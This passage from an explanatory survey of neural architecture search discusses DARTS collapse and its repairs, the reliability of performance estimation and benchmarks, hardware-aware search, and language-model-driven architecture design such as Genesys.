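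Wang and colleagues also give a reason why the search should favor skip connections. In a ResNet, successive layers refine the same estimate, so swapping two of them does limited damage. When they swapped layers in a trained ResNet, its accuracy fell from 93.9% to 83.2%, while the accuracy of a plain chain of layers fell from 92.7% to 9.8%. The DARTS supernet resembled the ResNet, with accuracy falling from 88.4% to 81.1%.

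Suppose, then, that every arrow in a cell produces an estimate of the same ideal array $m^*$, and that each arrow mixes its input $x$ (the skip connection) with a convolution's output $o(x)$. The shares that minimise the variance of the mixture's error satisfy

$$\frac{\text{share of skip}}{\text{share of convolution}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(o(x) - m^*) - C}{\mathrm{Var}(x - m^*) - C}$$

where $C$ is the covariance of the two errors. The input $x$ is already the mixed output of an earlier arrow, so it is usually closer to $m^*$ than the output of one convolution is. If the variances are 1 for the input and 3 for the convolution, and the errors are unrelated, the skip connection gets 3/4 of the mixture. If further training halves the input's variance, it gets 6/7. The better the supernet becomes, the more the skip connection wins, and Wang and colleagues did see the gap widen as validation accuracy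 rose. This fits the way collapse sets in late. It also means that a large share for skip connections is normal in a healthy supernet and only does harm when the program uses it to choose the final cell.

Their repair leaves the search alone and changes the final choice:

1. Pick an arrow at random.
2. Remove each of its operations in turn, with all the others in place, and measure the supernet's validation accuracy.
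3. Keep the operation whose removal costs the most accuracy and delete the rest.
4. Train the supernet for five epochs so that it recovers, then go to the next arrow.
5. When every arrow has one operation, choose each node's two inputs by the same kind of removal test.

On CIFAR-10 in the original search space, the removal test and its extra training lowered the average error of first-order DARTS from 3.00% to 2.61% and doubled the search time to 0.8 GPU-days. Keeping the extra training but choosing the operations with the largest share gave 2.85%, so most of the gain came from the removal test.

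Then Wang and colleagues held all the architecture parameters at zero throughout the search, so that every operation had an equal share, and again chose operations by removal. The results were about as good, with errors of 2.87% in the original space and between 2.52% and 2.86% in S1 to S4. On NAS-Bench-201 they were better, with an error of 6.20%, compared with 11.89% for removal after an ordinary search and 45.7% for DARTS. This was close to the 5.63% error of the best network in the table.

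These figures are evidence against Wang and colleagues' emphasis on the final choice as well as against DARTS. If the final choice were the whole problem, removal should have worked equally well on both supernets. The gap between 11.89% and 6.20% suggests that learning the architecture parameters also damaged the supernet's weights. The figures also weaken the case for gradient-based search more generally, because the gradient for the architecture was the main idea of DARTS, and a supernet trained without it did about as well.

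### Unfair competition

Chu and colleagues trace collapse to how the operations compete during training. A skip connection has no weights, so it is useful from the first step, whereas a convolution starts from random weights. Next to a convolution, a skip connection also forms a ResNet-like block, which makes the whole supernet easier to train. Its share therefore grows quickly, and because the softmax makes the shares add up to one, the convolutions that make it useful lose share. The final step then keeps the skip connection and discards the convolution.

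If this is right, removing either the exclusive competition or the skip connection's advantage should stop the collapse. Chu and colleagues removed the competition by replacing the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each operation, $\sigma = 1/(1+e^{-\alpha})$, which lies between 0 and 1 whatever the values for the other operations. They also added a loss term proportional to $-(\sigma - 0.5)^2$ for each operation, which pushes the sigmoid values towards 0 or 1 so that rounding changes them less. Seven searches on CIFAR-10 gave an average accuracy of 97.46%. A search run directly on ImageNet chose a skip connection for only one layer and reached 75.6%, compared with 66.4% for DARTS.

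The *DARTS-* team removed the advantage and kept the softmax. They added a second skip connection to every arrow, outside the competition, with a fixed coefficient that starts at 1 and falls to 0 by the end of the search. This connection helps the supernet train, so the candidate skip connection no longer gets credit for that. They varied the starting coefficient in S3, with three searches for each value:

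| Starting coefficient | 0 (plain DARTS) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Test error** | 4.58% | 3.11% | 3.04% | 2.76% | 2.65% |

The steady improvement is good evidence that the training advantage matters. However, unfair competition from skip connections cannot explain DARTS's poor results in S4, which has no skip connections among its candidates. DARTS did worse on CIFAR-10 in S4 than in S1, S2 or S3, and the additional skip connection still cut the error from 7.20% to 2.86%. The additional connection may have helped by letting gradients reach the early layers.

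The table compares test errors on CIFAR-10 in the four spaces.

| Method | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 3.84% | 4.85% | 3.34% | 7.20% |
| Stopping on curvature | 3.01% | 3.26% | 2.74% | 3.71% |
| RobustDARTS, larger weight penalty | 2.78% | 3.31% | 2.51% | 3.56% |
| Choice by removal | 3.50% | 2.79% | 2.49% | 2.64% |
| Choice by removal, parameters fixed | 2.86% | 2.59% | 2.52% | 2.58% |
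| Additional skip connection | 2.68% | 2.63% | 2.42% | 2.86% |

Differences of a few tenths of a point between the repairs mean little, partly because *DARTS-* reported the lowest error among three networks, while Zela and colleagues chose theirs on validation data. But every repair beats DARTS in every space, and those that change the final choice or the competition do best in S2 and S4, where DARTS failed worst.

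Other researchers limited the number of skip connections. According to *LP-NAS* (2026), DARTS+ stops the search when a normal cell contains two or more skip connections, or when the ranking of the architecture parameters has stayed the same for a set number of epochs. *DARTS+* (2019) describes the collapse as overfitting of the supernet. Such rules can hide how much of a method's success comes from the limit. When *DARTS-* removed the cap of two skip connections and a related safeguard from another variant, P-DARTS, the average accuracy of P-DARTS was 96.48%, worse than plain DARTS. Adding the extra skip connection that *DARTS-* proposes raised it to 97.28%.

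### Decay on the architecture parameters

Ye, Li and colleagues (2022), in *β-DARTS*, changed the outer loop with one extra line of code. They add a penalty to the validation loss that trains the architecture parameters:

$$L_{\text{Beta}} = \log \sum_k e^{\alpha_k}$$

The program averages this over all the arrows and multiplies it by a strength $\lambda$, which rises from zero during the search. The gradient of the penalty with respect to each $\alpha_k$ equals that operation's share of the mixture, so the penalty lowers the leading operation's parameter the most. Suppose three operations have parameters 1, 0 and 0, which give shares of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. If the learning rate times $\lambda$ is 1, one plain gradient step on the penalty moves the parameters to 0.42, −0.21 and −0.21, and the shares to 0.49, 0.26 and 0.26. An operation can therefore keep a large share only if giving it more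 weight keeps reducing the validation loss.

DARTS already penalised the squares of the architecture parameters, but Ye and colleagues found that this did little because the optimiser rescales each parameter's gradient and so partly cancels the penalty. The parameters drifted away from zero and their spread kept growing. With the new penalty, the spread stopped growing.

Four searches on NAS-Bench-201 with different random starts all found the same network. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.36%, against 94.37% for the best network in the table, and it was the best in the table on CIFAR-100. The result depends on how the strength $\lambda$ is set. When Ye and colleagues lowered $\lambda$ from 25 to zero during the search instead of raising it, accuracy was only 54.30%, the same as plain DARTS. They used a maximum $\lambda$ of 50 on this benchmark and 0.5 for CIFAR-10 in the original DARTS space.

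### Shrinking the supernet gradually

The penalty in *β-DARTS* keeps the shares fairly even, which leaves a large jump from the mixture to a single operation at the end. *FX-DARTS* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) removes that jump by deleting operations during the search. It also drops two DARTS rules, so each cell can have its own structure and a node can keep any number of inputs.

The softmax now runs over all the operations entering a node, and the loss includes the entropy of the resulting shares $a$:

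$$H = -\sum a \log a$$

Entropy is high when the shares are even and zero when one operation has everything. Four equal shares give 1.39, and shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.94. Minimising it therefore concentrates each node on a few operations. A search goes as follows:

1. Train the supernet for eight epochs without the entropy term.
2. For another eight epochs, hold the weights still and update only the architecture parameters, now with the entropy term.
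3. After each update, delete every operation whose share is below 0.02. If the entropy fell more slowly than planned, multiply the strength of the entropy term by 1.05; otherwise, multiply it by 0.95.
4. Give the weights new random values, keep the architecture parameters, and start again, for five rounds in total.

The resets are meant to stop the architecture from adapting to one particular set of weights. Liu and colleagues had found a separate validation set for the architecture parameters essential, but this search omits it and relies on strong data augmentation instead.

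Rao and colleagues retrained the best-known published cells with the same recipe as their own networks. On CIFAR-100, their best network averaged 78.3%, compared with 77.4% for the best rival, the NASNet cell from reinforcement learning. On CIFAR-10, the gain almost disappeared, with both their best network and the best rival at 96.0%. The *β-DARTS* cell scored 76.8% on CIFAR-100 and the second-order DARTS cell 76.7%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Liu and colleagues had published the best DARTS cell from several searches, so it had probably already avoided collapse.

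In an ablation, Rao and colleagues ran a plain DARTS-style search in the enlarged space and measured 82.7% accuracy over the pooled test images of four datasets. The full method reached 83.5%. Separating weight training from the architecture updates and adding only the resets or only the shrinking gave about 83.2%, which is most of the gain. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that flexible networks have not shown an overwhelming advantage over those from the restricted space.

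### Where the method stands in 2026

Researchers are still working on collapse. The survey *HERCULES* (2026) describes a growing number of methods that look for flatter regions, for example by checking whether accuracy holds up under small changes to the architecture. In *MIDAS*, Subbotko (2026) argues that differentiable search has had limited use in practice because it is unstable. MIDAS replaces the fixed architecture parameters with numbers that a small attention module computes for each image, and it scores pairs of inputs together because every node will keep two. It found networks with errors of 2.49% in S2 and 2.59% in S4, the lowest among the methods Subbotko compared. On NAS-Bench-201, three of four searches reached the same network that Ye and colleagues found.

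MIDAS also uses a weight penalty ten times stronger than DARTS does, which is the repair Zela and colleagues proposed in 2019. Subbotko ran plain DARTS with the MIDAS settings and got an average accuracy of 88.95% on NAS-Bench-201, compared with 54.30% for standard DARTS. So the settings alone recovered most of the lost accuracy, and the attention module added another five points.

Most of the evidence for these repairs comes from small images. Two of them also worked in searches directly on ImageNet, where the sigmoid version reached 75.6% accuracy and the additional skip connection 76.2%. The *DARTS-* network also worked well as the base of an object detector. Stopping early did less well on ImageNet. *TF-NAS* (2020) reports 75.7% for a search that stopped when the ranking of operations settled, against 76.1% for its own sampling method stopped at the same epoch. Ye and colleagues reached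 76.1% and Rao and colleagues 76.4% by searching on small images and then retraining the resulting network on ImageNet.

Only Zela and colleagues went well beyond image recognition. On Penn Treebank, RobustDARTS lowered the perplexity from 58.64 to 57.59, though they had the compute for only one repetition. They also searched for networks that estimate disparity, the shift of each point between two camera views, which is used to calculate depth. With the strongest data augmentation during the search, the final network's average error on one test set fell from 3.83 to 2.33. But the supernet's validation error rose from 4.49 to 7.45, so choosing the supernet with the lowest validation error would have led to one of the worse networks. Some of the gain may come from size, because the better network had 12.3 million weights and the other 9.7 million.

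## Do searched networks beat random choice and human design?

On the standard image benchmarks, searched networks usually beat networks picked at random from the same search space, but often by only a few tenths of a percentage point. A better training recipe can improve accuracy by several times as much. The case for search is stronger when the space contains many poor networks, or when the network also has to run fast on a particular device.

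Doubts about searched networks begin with how searches score their candidates. Faster scoring lets a search try more networks, but the scores are less reliable. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, estimated the compute time per candidate on CIFAR-10. Training each one separately, as the random search in *DARTS* did, takes about four GPU-hours. Stopping weak candidates early cuts the average to 19 minutes, and scoring candidates with shared weights cuts it to 0.8 minutes.

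### Short training and rank correlation

The simplest way to reduce computation is to train every candidate for less time, but the network that learns fastest at first may not be the best in the end. Li and Talwalkar ran the DARTS search four times and trained the four resulting cells from scratch. The cell that ranked first after 100 epochs, with an error of 7.51%, ranked last after 600 epochs, with an error of 3.05%. The best cell after 600 epochs, with an error of 2.77%, had ranked third after 100. DARTS makes its final choice after 100 epochs, so it would have chosen the worst of the four.

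Researchers measure this kind of agreement with a rank correlation, most often Kendall's tau. It looks at every pair of networks and checks whether two scores put the pair in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs on which the scores agree and $D$ the number on which they disagree. A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other. For the four DARTS cells, the rankings at 100 and 600 epochs agree on two pairs and disagree on four, so $\tau$ is −0.33.

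Here are five invented networks with their accuracy after full training and two cheap scores:

| Network | Accuracy after full training | Cheap score 1 | Cheap score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94.0% | 71 | 75 |
| B | 93.5% | 74 | 74 |
| C | 93.0% | 75 | 60 |
| D | 92.0% | 68 | 68 |
| E | 90.0% | 60 | 71 |

Five networks make ten pairs. Score 1 misorders three of them (A and B, A and C, B and C), so $\tau = (7-3)/10 = 0.4$. Score 2 also misorders three (C and D, C and E, D and E), so its $\tau$ is the same. But a search that keeps the top scorer picks C under score 1 and A under score 2. Tau counts all pairs equally, while a search depends mostly on ranking the best networks correctly. With score 1, the search could still recover A by fully training its three best candidates, which is why many low-compute searches finish by retraining a few finalists.

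An evolutionary search has a further problem because it would use its next candidates to test variations of C. We can roughly estimate the loss by assuming that the true and approximate scores jointly follow a normal distribution. On average, the top scorer's improvement over a random network is then a fraction $\sin(\pi\tau/2)$ of the improvement a perfect ranking would give. That is 31% for a tau of 0.2, 59% for 0.4 and 91% for 0.73.

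### Weight sharing

Hieu Pham and colleagues made weight sharing popular in 2018 with ENAS. Its controller works like Zoph and Le's, but each string of choices selects a path through one supernet. ENAS alternates between two steps. It first trains the shared weights on training images, using architectures that the controller draws. It then freezes the weights, scores new draws on validation images, and updates the controller with REINFORCE. Because ENAS doesn't train each candidate separately, one search took about half a GPU-day, compared with 2,000 GPU-days for the NASNet search.

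The shared weights have to serve many networks at once. If a convolution can take its input from either of two earlier states, a training update prompted by one input also changes the filter used for the other, as *Low-Rank Weight Sharing for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) explains. The shared filter may then suit neither input as well as a separate filter would. *Debiased One-shot NAS via Density-aware Sampling* notes that this interference grows as candidates share more weights, and that some methods therefore shrink the search space or train separate supernets for different parts of it.

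*Low-Rank Weight Sharing for Neural Architecture Search* proposes a compromise. Each input $i$ uses the common weights $W$ plus a small correction of its own:

$$W_i' = W + A_i B_i$$

$A_i$ and $B_i$ are thin matrices, so the correction needs few numbers. For a 64×64 weight matrix, a separate copy would take 4,096 numbers, while a correction of rank 4 takes 512. The search begins with ordinary sharing, and the filters gradually specialise during training.

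### Learned predictors

Another way to save compute is to train a modest number of networks fully and fit a model that predicts accuracy from the encoding. The method in *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* has three steps:

1. Train a random sample of architectures and fit a regression model to their validation accuracies.
2. Use the model to predict the accuracy of a large number of other random architectures.
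3. Train the ones with the highest predictions and keep the best on validation data.

On NAS-Bench-101, this method was more than 20 times as sample-efficient as aging evolution. A search needs only the order of the candidates, so many newer predictors learn to rank pairs or lists of networks instead of predicting their accuracy, as *Loss Functions for Predictor-Based Neural Architecture Search* describes.

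White, Zela and colleagues (2021), in *How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?*, compared 31 scoring methods under 154 combinations of preparation time and time per candidate. On NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-10, only seven of the methods were best for at least one combination. With about a million seconds of preparation, enough to train roughly 55 networks, the best method was a predictor built from decision trees, with a tau of 0.73. Weight sharing did not rank networks well, though White and colleagues note that searches with shared weights still find good networks. When there was time to train each candidate partly, the best method was to add up its training losses.

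These figures come from networks drawn at random across the whole space, so they overstate how well the predictors would work in an evolutionary search, which has to compare a good network with its own mutated copies. White and colleagues imitated this by taking the best five of 50 random networks and changing up to three features of each to make 200 test networks. The learned predictors did significantly worse on these, while short training and the proxies described below did about as well as before.

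### Scores before training

Zero-cost proxies score an untrained network using a single batch of data. One, Jacobian covariance, measures how similarly the network responds to different images. If it responds to all of them in nearly the same way, it will probably have trouble learning to tell them apart. Others, such as SynFlow, adapt measures used in pruning research to estimate which weights a network can do without.

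Jacobian covariance and SynFlow take about three seconds to score a network. White and colleagues found that both beat every learned predictor on NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201, even after the predictors had 30 hours of preparation. On NAS-Bench-201, however, this is a weak test of the predictors, because training one network takes about five hours and 30 hours therefore gives a predictor only about six examples to learn from.

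None of the six proxies they tested did well in the larger DARTS space. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RiPPLE*, likewise report that no single proxy performs well across search spaces, and *Searching with Sparse Histories* (2026) found proxies unreliable for dense prediction, meaning tasks that need an output for every part of an image.

Proxies are more useful as additional inputs to a learned predictor. When White and colleagues gave a predictor the summed training losses and the Jacobian covariance, its tau was up to 30% higher than the next-best method's. *FENAS* (2026) computes many proxy scores for each network, puts them on a common scale, and combines them into a small set of features. A small model then learns how to weight the features from very few fully trained networks. FENAS ignores the networks' wiring, on the view that a model with so few examples does better to learn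 how to combine proxies than to learn what a good graph looks like.

*ZAPS* (2026) chooses a small, non-redundant set of proxies and revises it as the search trains more networks. It outperformed every competing method at moderate budgets on two benchmarks, across 200 random starts on each. Both benchmarks are small spaces of image classifiers, where some proxies were already known to work.

### Random search with a fair budget

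Li and Talwalkar asked how much of these methods' success a much simpler search could reproduce. Published comparisons with random search had sampled very few architectures. The ENAS comparison used one on each benchmark, and the CIFAR-10 comparison in *DARTS* used 24.

Their first baseline, ASHA, trains many random architectures for one epoch. It gives the best quarter four times as much training and repeats this with each remaining group, up to 300 epochs. Out of 256 candidates, roughly 64 would reach four epochs, 16 would reach 16 epochs, and four would reach 64 epochs. In nine GPU-days, ASHA tried more than 700 architectures on CIFAR-10.

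Their second baseline uses weight sharing without a controller or architecture parameters. Each batch of images updates the shared weights used by one randomly chosen architecture. After training, the program scores thousands of random architectures with those weights and keeps the best. Both baselines used the DARTS search space.

| Method | CIFAR-10 error, average of ten training runs | Best run | Penn Treebank perplexity |
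|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, early stopping | 3.03% | 2.85% | 56.4 |
| Random search, shared weights | 2.85% | 2.71% | 55.5 |
| DARTS, second-order, rerun | 2.78% | 2.62% | 55.9 |
| ENAS, as published | – | 2.89% | 56.3 |
| ENAS, retested by Liu and colleagues | – | 2.91% | 58.6 |

Random search with early stopping roughly matched ENAS. The often-quoted comparison of 2.85% error for random search with 2.89% for ENAS is a little generous to random search, because 2.85% is the best of ten training runs. The average of those runs, 3.03%, is level with first-order DARTS and clearly better than the 3.29% that *DARTS* reports for random search.

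Random search with shared weights came within 0.07 points of DARTS, less than the variation between training runs. This suggests that the controller in ENAS and the architecture gradient in DARTS add little beyond what weight sharing provides. However, Li and Talwalkar tuned this baseline by training the supernet for longer and making it wider, which lowered the average error of the selected cells from 3.45% to 3.03% before the final tests. Results also varied between searches, with errors between 2.85% and 3.00% across six complete searches, and a perplexity of 56.5 instead of 55.5 in a second search on Penn Treebank.

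They also checked twelve architecture search papers published at three leading conferences since 2018. None provided everything needed to reproduce its result exactly, and all of them omitted the random seeds.

### The recipe, the space or the search?

High final accuracy can come from the training recipe, from a search space that people have filled with good networks, or from the search itself. In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) separated these effects by comparing each method with the average random network from its own search space. This baseline is easier to beat than random search, which keeps the best of many random networks.

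"NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard" compared eight search methods, including DARTS and ENAS, with random choice on five image datasets. For each method and dataset, the researchers ran the search eight times, drew eight random architectures from the same space, and trained all sixteen with the method's own code, so any difference between the two groups comes from the search. In 13 of the 40 combinations, the searched networks were worse on average than the random ones, and in only seven did they gain more than 1%. The largest gain (2.9%) and the largest loss (3.4%, by ENAS) were both on CIFAR-100. Only P-DARTS beat random choice on all five datasets. The methods had been tuned on CIFAR-10, which may be why their results varied so much on the other datasets.

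Yang and colleagues then measured how much other choices matter on CIFAR-10:

| What changed | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training recipe, from the simplest to the most elaborate | over 3 points |
| Searching instead of picking at random, best of the eight methods | 0.69 points |
| Replacing the DARTS operations with a deliberately poor list | 0.18 points |
| Random seed of the final training, same network | 0.13 points on average, at most 0.39 |

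The elaborate recipe used stronger data augmentation, 1,500 epochs instead of 600, wider networks and a few other additions. Trained this way, the best of eight random networks reached 98.15% accuracy, 0.25 points below the best published result at the time. The same recipes had a similar effect on ResNet-50, a human design, so the gain has little to do with searched cells.

Networks in the DARTS space also differ little in accuracy, so a search has little to gain. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random networks from the space with the standard recipe. Their accuracy averaged 97.03% and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. The published DARTS cell's 2.76% error corresponds to 97.24% accuracy, which is within one standard deviation of the average.

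The differences are so small that even full training gives an unstable ranking. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 networks twice with different seeds, the two rankings had a tau of only 0.48. Changing the number of cells gave a tau of 0.54 and moved some networks by 18 places. Methods that search with eight cells and then build a network with 20 therefore lose some of what they learned about the ranking.

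Also in 2019, Saining Xie and three colleagues at Facebook removed the search in *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*. They drew the wiring from random graph models that mathematicians had developed for other purposes. In the best-performing version, the program places nodes in a ring, links each to its nearest neighbours, and re-routes most of the links at random. It then numbers the nodes and points every link from the lower-numbered node to the higher-numbered one. Each node adds up its inputs and applies a 3×3 separable convolution.

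Five such networks, with no selection among them, averaged 74.7% on ImageNet within the usual limit on computation for mobile networks, compared with 74.0% for NASNet-A and 75.7% for the best evolved cell. At the size of ResNet-50, the random networks averaged 79.0%, compared with 77.1% for ResNet-50 itself. So changing the wiring can improve on a strong human design, even without a search. People had still designed the network generator by choosing the operation, the number of stages and the graph model, and Xie's team concluded that researchers should put more effort into designing such generators.

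Some of this evidence reflects the DARTS space more than it reflects search. If nearly every network in a space is good, no search method can do much better than random choice. Yang and colleagues call for spaces that contain both good and bad designs. In einspace, where most networks are poor, evolution starting from ResNet-18 did far better than random search, which fits this explanation. Real and colleagues also found in 2018 that random search did worse than evolution.

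### Tables of trained networks

Fair comparisons are expensive. Li and Talwalkar's experiments took several months and tens of thousands of dollars. Tabular benchmarks avoid most of this work by training every network in a search space once and publishing the results. Researchers can then look up each network's score instead of computing it, so they can repeat a search hundreds of times on a laptop and compare every method on the same search space and training recipe.

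NAS-Bench-101, which Chris Ying and colleagues published in 2019, holds CIFAR-10 results for all its networks after 4, 12, 36 and 108 epochs. Its cells have up to five inner nodes and nine connections. NAS-Bench-201 has far fewer networks, and only 6,466 of its 15,625 descriptions are distinct, but it records full training curves on three datasets. Larger spaces have too many networks to train them all, so their benchmarks use samples, such as 23,000 networks from the DARTS space and 14,000 recurrent cells for text.

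On NAS-Bench-201, Dong and Yang gave several methods the same simulated training time. On CIFAR-10, aging evolution found networks that averaged 93.92% accuracy, and random search found networks that averaged 93.70%. Neither average beat the 93.97% of ResNet, a human design that is also in the search space. The best network in the benchmark reaches 94.37%.

The tables also have limits. A method's settings can be tuned until it does well on one of them, just as with an ordinary dataset. The penalty in *β-DARTS*, for example, needed very different strengths on NAS-Bench-201 and in the DARTS space. A good rank on one task also doesn't guarantee a good rank on another. In TransNAS-Bench-101, a table covering seven vision tasks, moving an architecture directly from one task to another is often worse than random search on the new task, according to *Searching with Sparse Histories*. Deng and Lindauer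 write in *literature on neural architecture search*, a running list of papers, that the field's empirical evaluations still lag behind those in other areas of machine learning.

### Searching for speed

Search has a clearer advantage when accuracy is not the only goal. People have good intuitions about which layers are accurate, but it is hard to guess how fast hundreds of combinations of layer types, filter sizes and widths will run on a given chip. The number of operations is a poor guide to speed. "MnasNet: Platform-Aware Neural Architecture Search for Mobile", a 2018 paper by Mingxing Tan and colleagues at Google, reports that MobileNet and NASNet need about the same number of multiply-add operations, but MobileNet took 113 milliseconds per image on a phone and NASNet took 183.

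Tan and colleagues therefore ran every candidate on real phones and rewarded the controller with

$$\text{accuracy} \times \left(\frac{\text{running time}}{T}\right)^{-0.07}$$

where $T$ is the target time. They chose the exponent because doubling the running time usually buys about 5% more accuracy in relative terms. Since $2^{-0.07}$ is 0.953 and $1.05 \times 0.953$ is almost exactly 1, such a trade leaves the reward unchanged. With a target of 75 milliseconds, a network with 76% accuracy that takes 100 milliseconds earns 74.5, so it loses to one with 75% accuracy that meets the target.

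The resulting network reached 75.2% on ImageNet in 78 milliseconds. It was 1.8 times as fast as a version of the hand-designed MobileNetV2 that was slightly less accurate. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the search, because the search space was also new and let each block of the network differ. But the gain is far larger than the noise in the CIFAR-10 comparisons, and ProxylessNAS, which used gradient descent to search for a network for the same phone, found a similar advantage over MobileNetV2.

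For EfficientNet (2019), Tan and Quoc Le searched for only one small network, using the same kind of reward but with the number of operations in place of the running time. They then enlarged it by a fixed rule that increases depth, width and image size together. The largest version reached 84.3% accuracy on ImageNet with about an eighth of the weights of the best earlier network. In 2021, Irwan Bello and colleagues gave ResNets a modern training recipe and better scaling. The resulting networks matched the accuracy of EfficientNets and ran 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast on Google's TPU chips. The EfficientNet search had minimised the number of operations, which predicts running time poorly on that hardware.

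Unreliable accuracy scores can also make a search discard good candidates. *Adaptive Conformal Filtering for Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2026) tests a filter that discards unpromising candidates before the search spends more computing on them, using NAS-Bench-201 and running costs measured on a small graphics processor. The filter discarded no good candidates when the rewards were exact, but it discarded some when the experimenters added random noise, and with more noise some versions of the filter exceeded their allowed error rate.

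### What language models have taken from search

In 2019, David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le applied evolutionary search to the transformer. They included the standard transformer in the starting population and scored candidates by how well they learned to translate from English to German. The Evolved Transformer they found added convolutions to the lower layers and split some layers into parallel branches. It matched the standard transformer's translation quality with about 38% fewer weights. But the advantage did not carry over well when Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested it in 2021, along with many other proposed changes to the transformer, in one codebase. They found that most of the changes made no meaningful difference.

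So and colleagues tried again in 2021 with Primer, searching over low-level operations instead of ready-made layers. They gave each candidate the same amount of computing time, so a network had to learn quickly per hour and not just per step. Most of the gain came from two simple changes: squaring the output of the ReLU function and adding a small convolution after the layers that prepare the inputs to attention. At about 500 million weights, Primer reached the quality of a standard transformer with roughly a quarter of the training compute.

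Large models have adopted a few parts found by search, but not whole searched designs. NVIDIA used Primer's squared ReLU in Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion weights, but Primer's convolutions remain rare. Swish, a smooth alternative to ReLU, is more common. Prajit Ramachandran, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le found it in 2017 with an automatic search over activation functions. Other researchers had already proposed the same function under another name, but the search made it widely known. Llama 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 all use it inside SwiGLU, a gated layer that a person designed, and their attention layers are also human designs.

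Search is more useful for fitting an already trained language model to particular hardware. NVIDIA's method, Puzzle, trains alternatives to each layer that need less memory or computation and imitate the original layer's output. It scores each alternative by swapping it into the full model, then finds the combination of layers with the best total score within the limits on memory and running time. Finally, it trains the assembled model to imitate the original. From the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, Puzzle produced a model with 51 billion weights that generated text 2.17 times as fast and kept 98.4% of the original's benchmark performance.

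## What changes when a language model proposes the architectures?

In an evolutionary search, a language model can replace random mutation. The program puts earlier candidates and their scores into a prompt, and the model writes the code for a new network. The rest of the loop stays much the same. The program trains and scores the new network, then adds it to the record it uses to build later prompts.

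*EvoTreeNAD* (2026), for example, gives the language model a prompt that lists fixed requirements, such as a limit on the number of weights and the shapes of the input and output. The prompt can also include the code, training logs and scores of earlier networks. *EvoTreeNAD* instructs the model to propose several clearly different designs, which may refine the current network, explore something new or remove parts.

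Random mutation ignores most of what happened during training. The op mutation in aging evolution, for example, swaps in a random operation from a list of eight. A language model can respond to an unstable loss in the training log by adding a normalisation layer. It can also write operations that aren't on a predefined list, so researchers don't have to fix the search space in advance, which even a grammar requires. However, much of the code may not work, and the proposals lean towards designs common in the model's training data.

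### Getting code that runs

Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025), in *Language Modeling by Language Models*, describe Genesys, a system that searches for new kinds of language model. It designs the block, the group of layers that a language model repeats many times. Genesys starts from five human designs: the standard transformer and four alternatives that need less computation on long texts (Mamba2, RetNet, RWKV6 and TTT). It stores each design as a tree of units, such as an attention unit, with a piece of code for each unit. One round goes as follows:

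1. The program picks an earlier design, usually one that has scored well at several sizes.
2. A language model reads the design, its test results and related papers from a library of 297, and writes a research proposal. In 75% of cases the proposal changes one unit, in 20% it merges units from two designs, and in 5% it describes a block from scratch.
3. A second language model reviews the proposal and compares it with earlier ones to check that it is new. The proposal goes back for changes until its score is high enough.
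4. Other language models plan and write the code, one unit at a time.
5. After each unit, a checking program runs the block. It tests, for example, that the weights receive gradients and that no position in the text uses information from later positions. If the unit fails, the system returns to the last working version and tries again.

Writing a block one unit at a time helps because a single wrong unit can spoil the whole block. Suppose a block has five units and the model gets each one right half the time. If it writes whole blocks, it gets all five right once in 32 attempts on average, so it writes 160 units to get one working block. If it can keep each correct unit, it needs an average of two attempts per unit, or ten units in total.

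Cheng and colleagues tested the procedure on 100 proposals, and the full system produced valid code for 92% of them. The rate fell to 73% when the system wrote the whole block at once, and to 30% when the checking program was removed. Asking a model directly for the code succeeded only about 6% of the time. This used a fiftieth as many tokens, but it often produced trivial networks.

### Testing small, then larger

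Training every design at a useful size would take far too much computing, so Genesys uses what Cheng and colleagues call a ladder of scales. It has a budget for 1,000 designs with 14 million weights, each trained on 0.7 billion tokens. The number of designs falls at each larger size, down to five with 350 million weights, each trained on 50 billion tokens. The computation in a training run grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, so one run at the largest size takes about as much as 1,800 at the smallest. The five largest runs together take about nine times as much as the thousand smallest. The ladder relies on small networks ranking in roughly the same order as large ones, which is the same assumption behind short training.

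Over the first 300 designs, the population's average fitness, meaning its accuracy on a set of language tasks, rose by 4.1%. It rose by 3.4% when the system had no access to papers, and by 2.2%, about half as much, when the system chose earlier designs without seeing their scores. There was almost no improvement when the system could modify only the five starting designs rather than build on its earlier discoveries. After 1,000 designs the gain had reached 7.1% and seemed to be levelling off.

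The final comparison was much closer. Cheng and colleagues trained the five best new designs and five human ones with 350 million weights and tested them on nine language tasks. The best new design, GeoGate, a transformer with a modified attention unit, averaged 61.81%, and the standard transformer averaged 61.78%. On six of the nine tasks, the highest score among the five new designs beat the highest among the five human ones. GeoGate by itself beat all the human designs on three. Some of the tasks hardly distinguish models of this size. On one sentiment test, for example, all ten models scored between 53% and 57%, when guessing gives about 50%. The results support the claim that Genesys can match human designs, but not that it has improved on them.

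In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a first system, AIRA-Compose, that gave 11 language model agents 24 hours to combine known building blocks into networks with a few million weights. They then scaled the best designs up to 350 million, one billion and three billion weights for testing. The 14 resulting architectures are either AIRAformers, made from transformer parts, or AIRAhybrids, which mix transformer layers with Mamba layers.

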